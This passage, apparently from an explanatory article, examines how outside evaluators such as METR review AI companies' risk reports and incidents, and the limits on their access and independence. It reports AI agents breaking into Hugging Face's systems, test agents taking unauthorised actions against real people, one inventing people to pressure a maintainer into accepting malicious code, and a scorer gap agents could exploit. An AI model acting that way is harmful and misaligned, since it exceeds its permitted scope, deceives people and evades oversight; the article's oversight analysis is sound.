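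METR (2025) received Anthropic's unredacted report and a draft of a critical review by another team at Anthropic. It also sent written questions and interviewed key employees. METR agreed with the report's overall assessment of the risk. Anthropic's report team largely agreed with both reviews but did not endorse every concern. The team thought more discussion could have settled some disagreements, but chose to publish rather than wait.

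For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the internal review, along with answers to more than two dozen questions. It could also read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR (2026) gave readers its opinion of these redactions, based on their scope, whether they were material, the reasons Anthropic gave, and the balance between the company's interests and the public's.

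Anthropic revised the Opus 4.6 report during the review process. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, with an appendix on how the reviews differed. METR did much the same for Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk that AI could automate research. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, because it describes the report as METR first received it. If a company corrects its report and only the final review is available, the public can't tell what the reviewer caught.

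In that case METR found that a missing survey answer had been counted as a negative one. The crash bug is similar, since it also turns a missing result into a definite one. A reviewer with only the survey's totals would have found the survey error much harder to notice.

METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report had very different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the written report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

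The other review was part of a larger assessment for which Anthropic shared extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is substantial because companies set such thresholds so they can act before the risk becomes high. The two reviews covered different sections of the report, so their results don't show how much the extra access helped.

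A company that never uses its veto may still influence a review if the reviewers soften their criticism in advance. Vetoed reviews also leave no public trace, so the published ones may be those that companies minded least. METR acknowledges a similar weakness in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information.

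### Six days at OpenAI

METR had more raw material when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the work of the three investigators, two from METR's staff and one from Redwood Research who was working for METR under contract. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days on its premises. After they questioned in their first report how OpenAI had assembled the data, it invited them back for two more days. They pointed out in a second report that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again with a broader set of transcripts.

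The investigators ended up with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Each investigator would have had to read about 70 transcripts a day to finish them all during their six days on site. They gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI provided the credits for running these agents, so some of them presumably used OpenAI's own models, which could have shared blind spots with the models under investigation.

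The transcripts revealed a weakness in the evaluation. Agents had to retrieve a hidden piece of data to prove that they had broken into a target. Many believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up that check, so an agent could have passed by working out the hidden data without attacking the target as intended. A reviewer who saw only the final scores would have been unlikely to discover this.

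OpenAI excluded its own investigation process and planned repairs from the review, so the investigators could not establish whether OpenAI had fixed the right things. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators' private report had contained more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it gave feedback on structure, emphasis and tone.

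Even so, the repeated visits made the investigation much better. If the investigators had published after two days, they would have relied on data that both they and OpenAI later considered inadequate.

Outside review can also help before the reviewer reads anything. While collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic (2026) found a cybersecurity incident that it had missed in its own search.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

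Outside evaluators' tests have defects too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 in which AISI ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

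In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm.

AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, whereas the connection in Irregular's tests was accidental. But AISI also found that in some runs, an error in the evaluation's prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. Agents sometimes misbehaved even when their instructions were correct.

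The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI discovered it on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Nobody had set up a monitor to watch the evaluation while it ran. Reading transcripts would have been a good substitute in this case, because ten of the 122 runs contained unauthorised actions. A random sample of 20 runs would have had about an 84% chance of including at least one of those ten, if the sampled runs had finished.

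AISI said in its report that it planned to have METR carry out an independent review, and that the two organisations were still working out its scope. No outcome of that review was publicly known by early December 2026. AISI published an update on October 1 about security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained.

Anthropic also planned to have METR review both AISI's incident and its own. The agreement they later signed covers the four incidents in tests run for Anthropic. It gives METR eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend, and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

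### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

METR does not accept payment from companies for its independent assessments, but it accepts free credits for running their models. It used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, which is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments it announced in August 2026 after six months of fundraising. Government institutes such as AISI and CAISI have public budgets, so they also don't depend on fees from the companies they test.

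Anthropic and OpenAI still select their own reviewers, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that this concerns experts. By IEEE's definitions, METR's investigation at OpenAI had considerable financial independence but limited managerial independence, because OpenAI decided which dates the investigation covered and could remove information from the report.

Even a reviewer who takes no fee may want to be invited back, because reviews require access. Wijk and colleagues say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

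There are also few reviewers. METR and Redwood Research supplied the staff for both the test of OpenAI's monitors and the Hugging Face investigation. If people from the same two organisations examine every company, they may overlook the same kinds of defect at each one. Choosing reviewers at random, as the Gujarat trial did, would achieve little until there are more qualified reviewers.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing for evaluators:

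| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Evaluators in the upper two tiers can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it removed. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits even to METR. Graders, reward code and monitors are not on that list, and METR's access is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, so METR's staff may be able to read this code if those teams can. They may not have time to, since their work also covers the company's risks, incidents and general practices.

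According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because a bank can't end its supervision by declining to renew an agreement and doesn't choose which regulator sends the inspectors.

### Reasons for limiting access

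Companies object to open-ended access mainly because reviewers could reveal trade secrets. As of October 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources, although both had publicly supported editorial independence the month before. Anthropic replied that the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods and conclusions. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not ask to approve the full text.

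Some of the information companies withhold is legitimately secret, but readers may need it to judge a risk, as with the amount of training involved in OpenAI's accidental grading. A reviewer could read such a figure in private, do the calculation and publish only the conclusion. METR's recent agreements with Anthropic come close to this by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. Readers still have to trust METR, but they no longer have to rely on the company alone.

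The companies also fear that evaluators working inside one company could carry its methods to a rival. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. The first measure could discourage staff from speaking frankly, and METR has proposed that companies allow private interviews with their employees. The second would worsen the shortage of reviewers.

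Two incidents at METR lend some support to worries about security. In March 2026 one of its researchers put an AI-written application online, and a fault silently turned off its login check, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. An attacker stole a key and used about $600,000 worth of free model credits over three weeks. METR had also accidentally loaded sensitive model data into a database behind its public transcript viewer, where a bug could have exposed it. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a bounty.

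METR found no evidence that anyone had obtained sensitive information in either incident. METR (2026) says that a security consultant checked its findings on the stolen key, and that it now reviews the security of applications before its researchers put them online. It also describes other precautions, such as letting researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study. These incidents are a good reason to have reviewers use the company's own computers, as METR now does at Anthropic, but a weaker reason to refuse access, because reviewers using those computers can read sensitive code without taking a copy away.

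Reviews are also hard to do quickly, because they take up the time of the engineers who understand the system, often just before a release or just after an incident. OpenAI's staff were still investigating the Hugging Face attack while they answered METR's questions. A company can publish a risk report first and have it reviewed afterward, as long as the reviewers assess the original version as well as the corrected one. But reviewing reward code after training would be too late to keep a defect out of the model.

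### Proposals and legal duties

METR has proposed that companies keep systematic records of incidents in which AI agents act against their users' intentions, and investigate the worst ones thoroughly. Independent researchers would lead or review these investigations, and could run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Access to training data would help reviewers find defects in reward code, since a bad reward may be visible only in the training records.

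In October METR also called for assessments to appear promptly and to state any redactions and limits on access. Companies could meet these requirements with little effort. Readers would then know whether a reviewer had examined the underlying system or only a written report, and the Voatz reviews show how badly they need that information.

RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by companies. Legal protection would matter most for people whom no company has invited to review its systems. The researcher who reported METR's database bug received a bounty, but someone who finds a similar fault in a company's monitor has no guarantee of similar treatment. Switzerland's law on publishing voting software goes further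 than most proposals for AI.

In late September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement that provides for independent evaluations but gives no clear instructions for carrying them out. A company could probably satisfy the agreement with a review of a written report.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models, unless, for example, they have searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. They also agree to give the evaluators adequate access, information and time. This commitment covers testing the model, which outsiders can do without reading the company's own graders or monitors.

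California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to hire an evaluator, so a company could comply by reporting that none took part.
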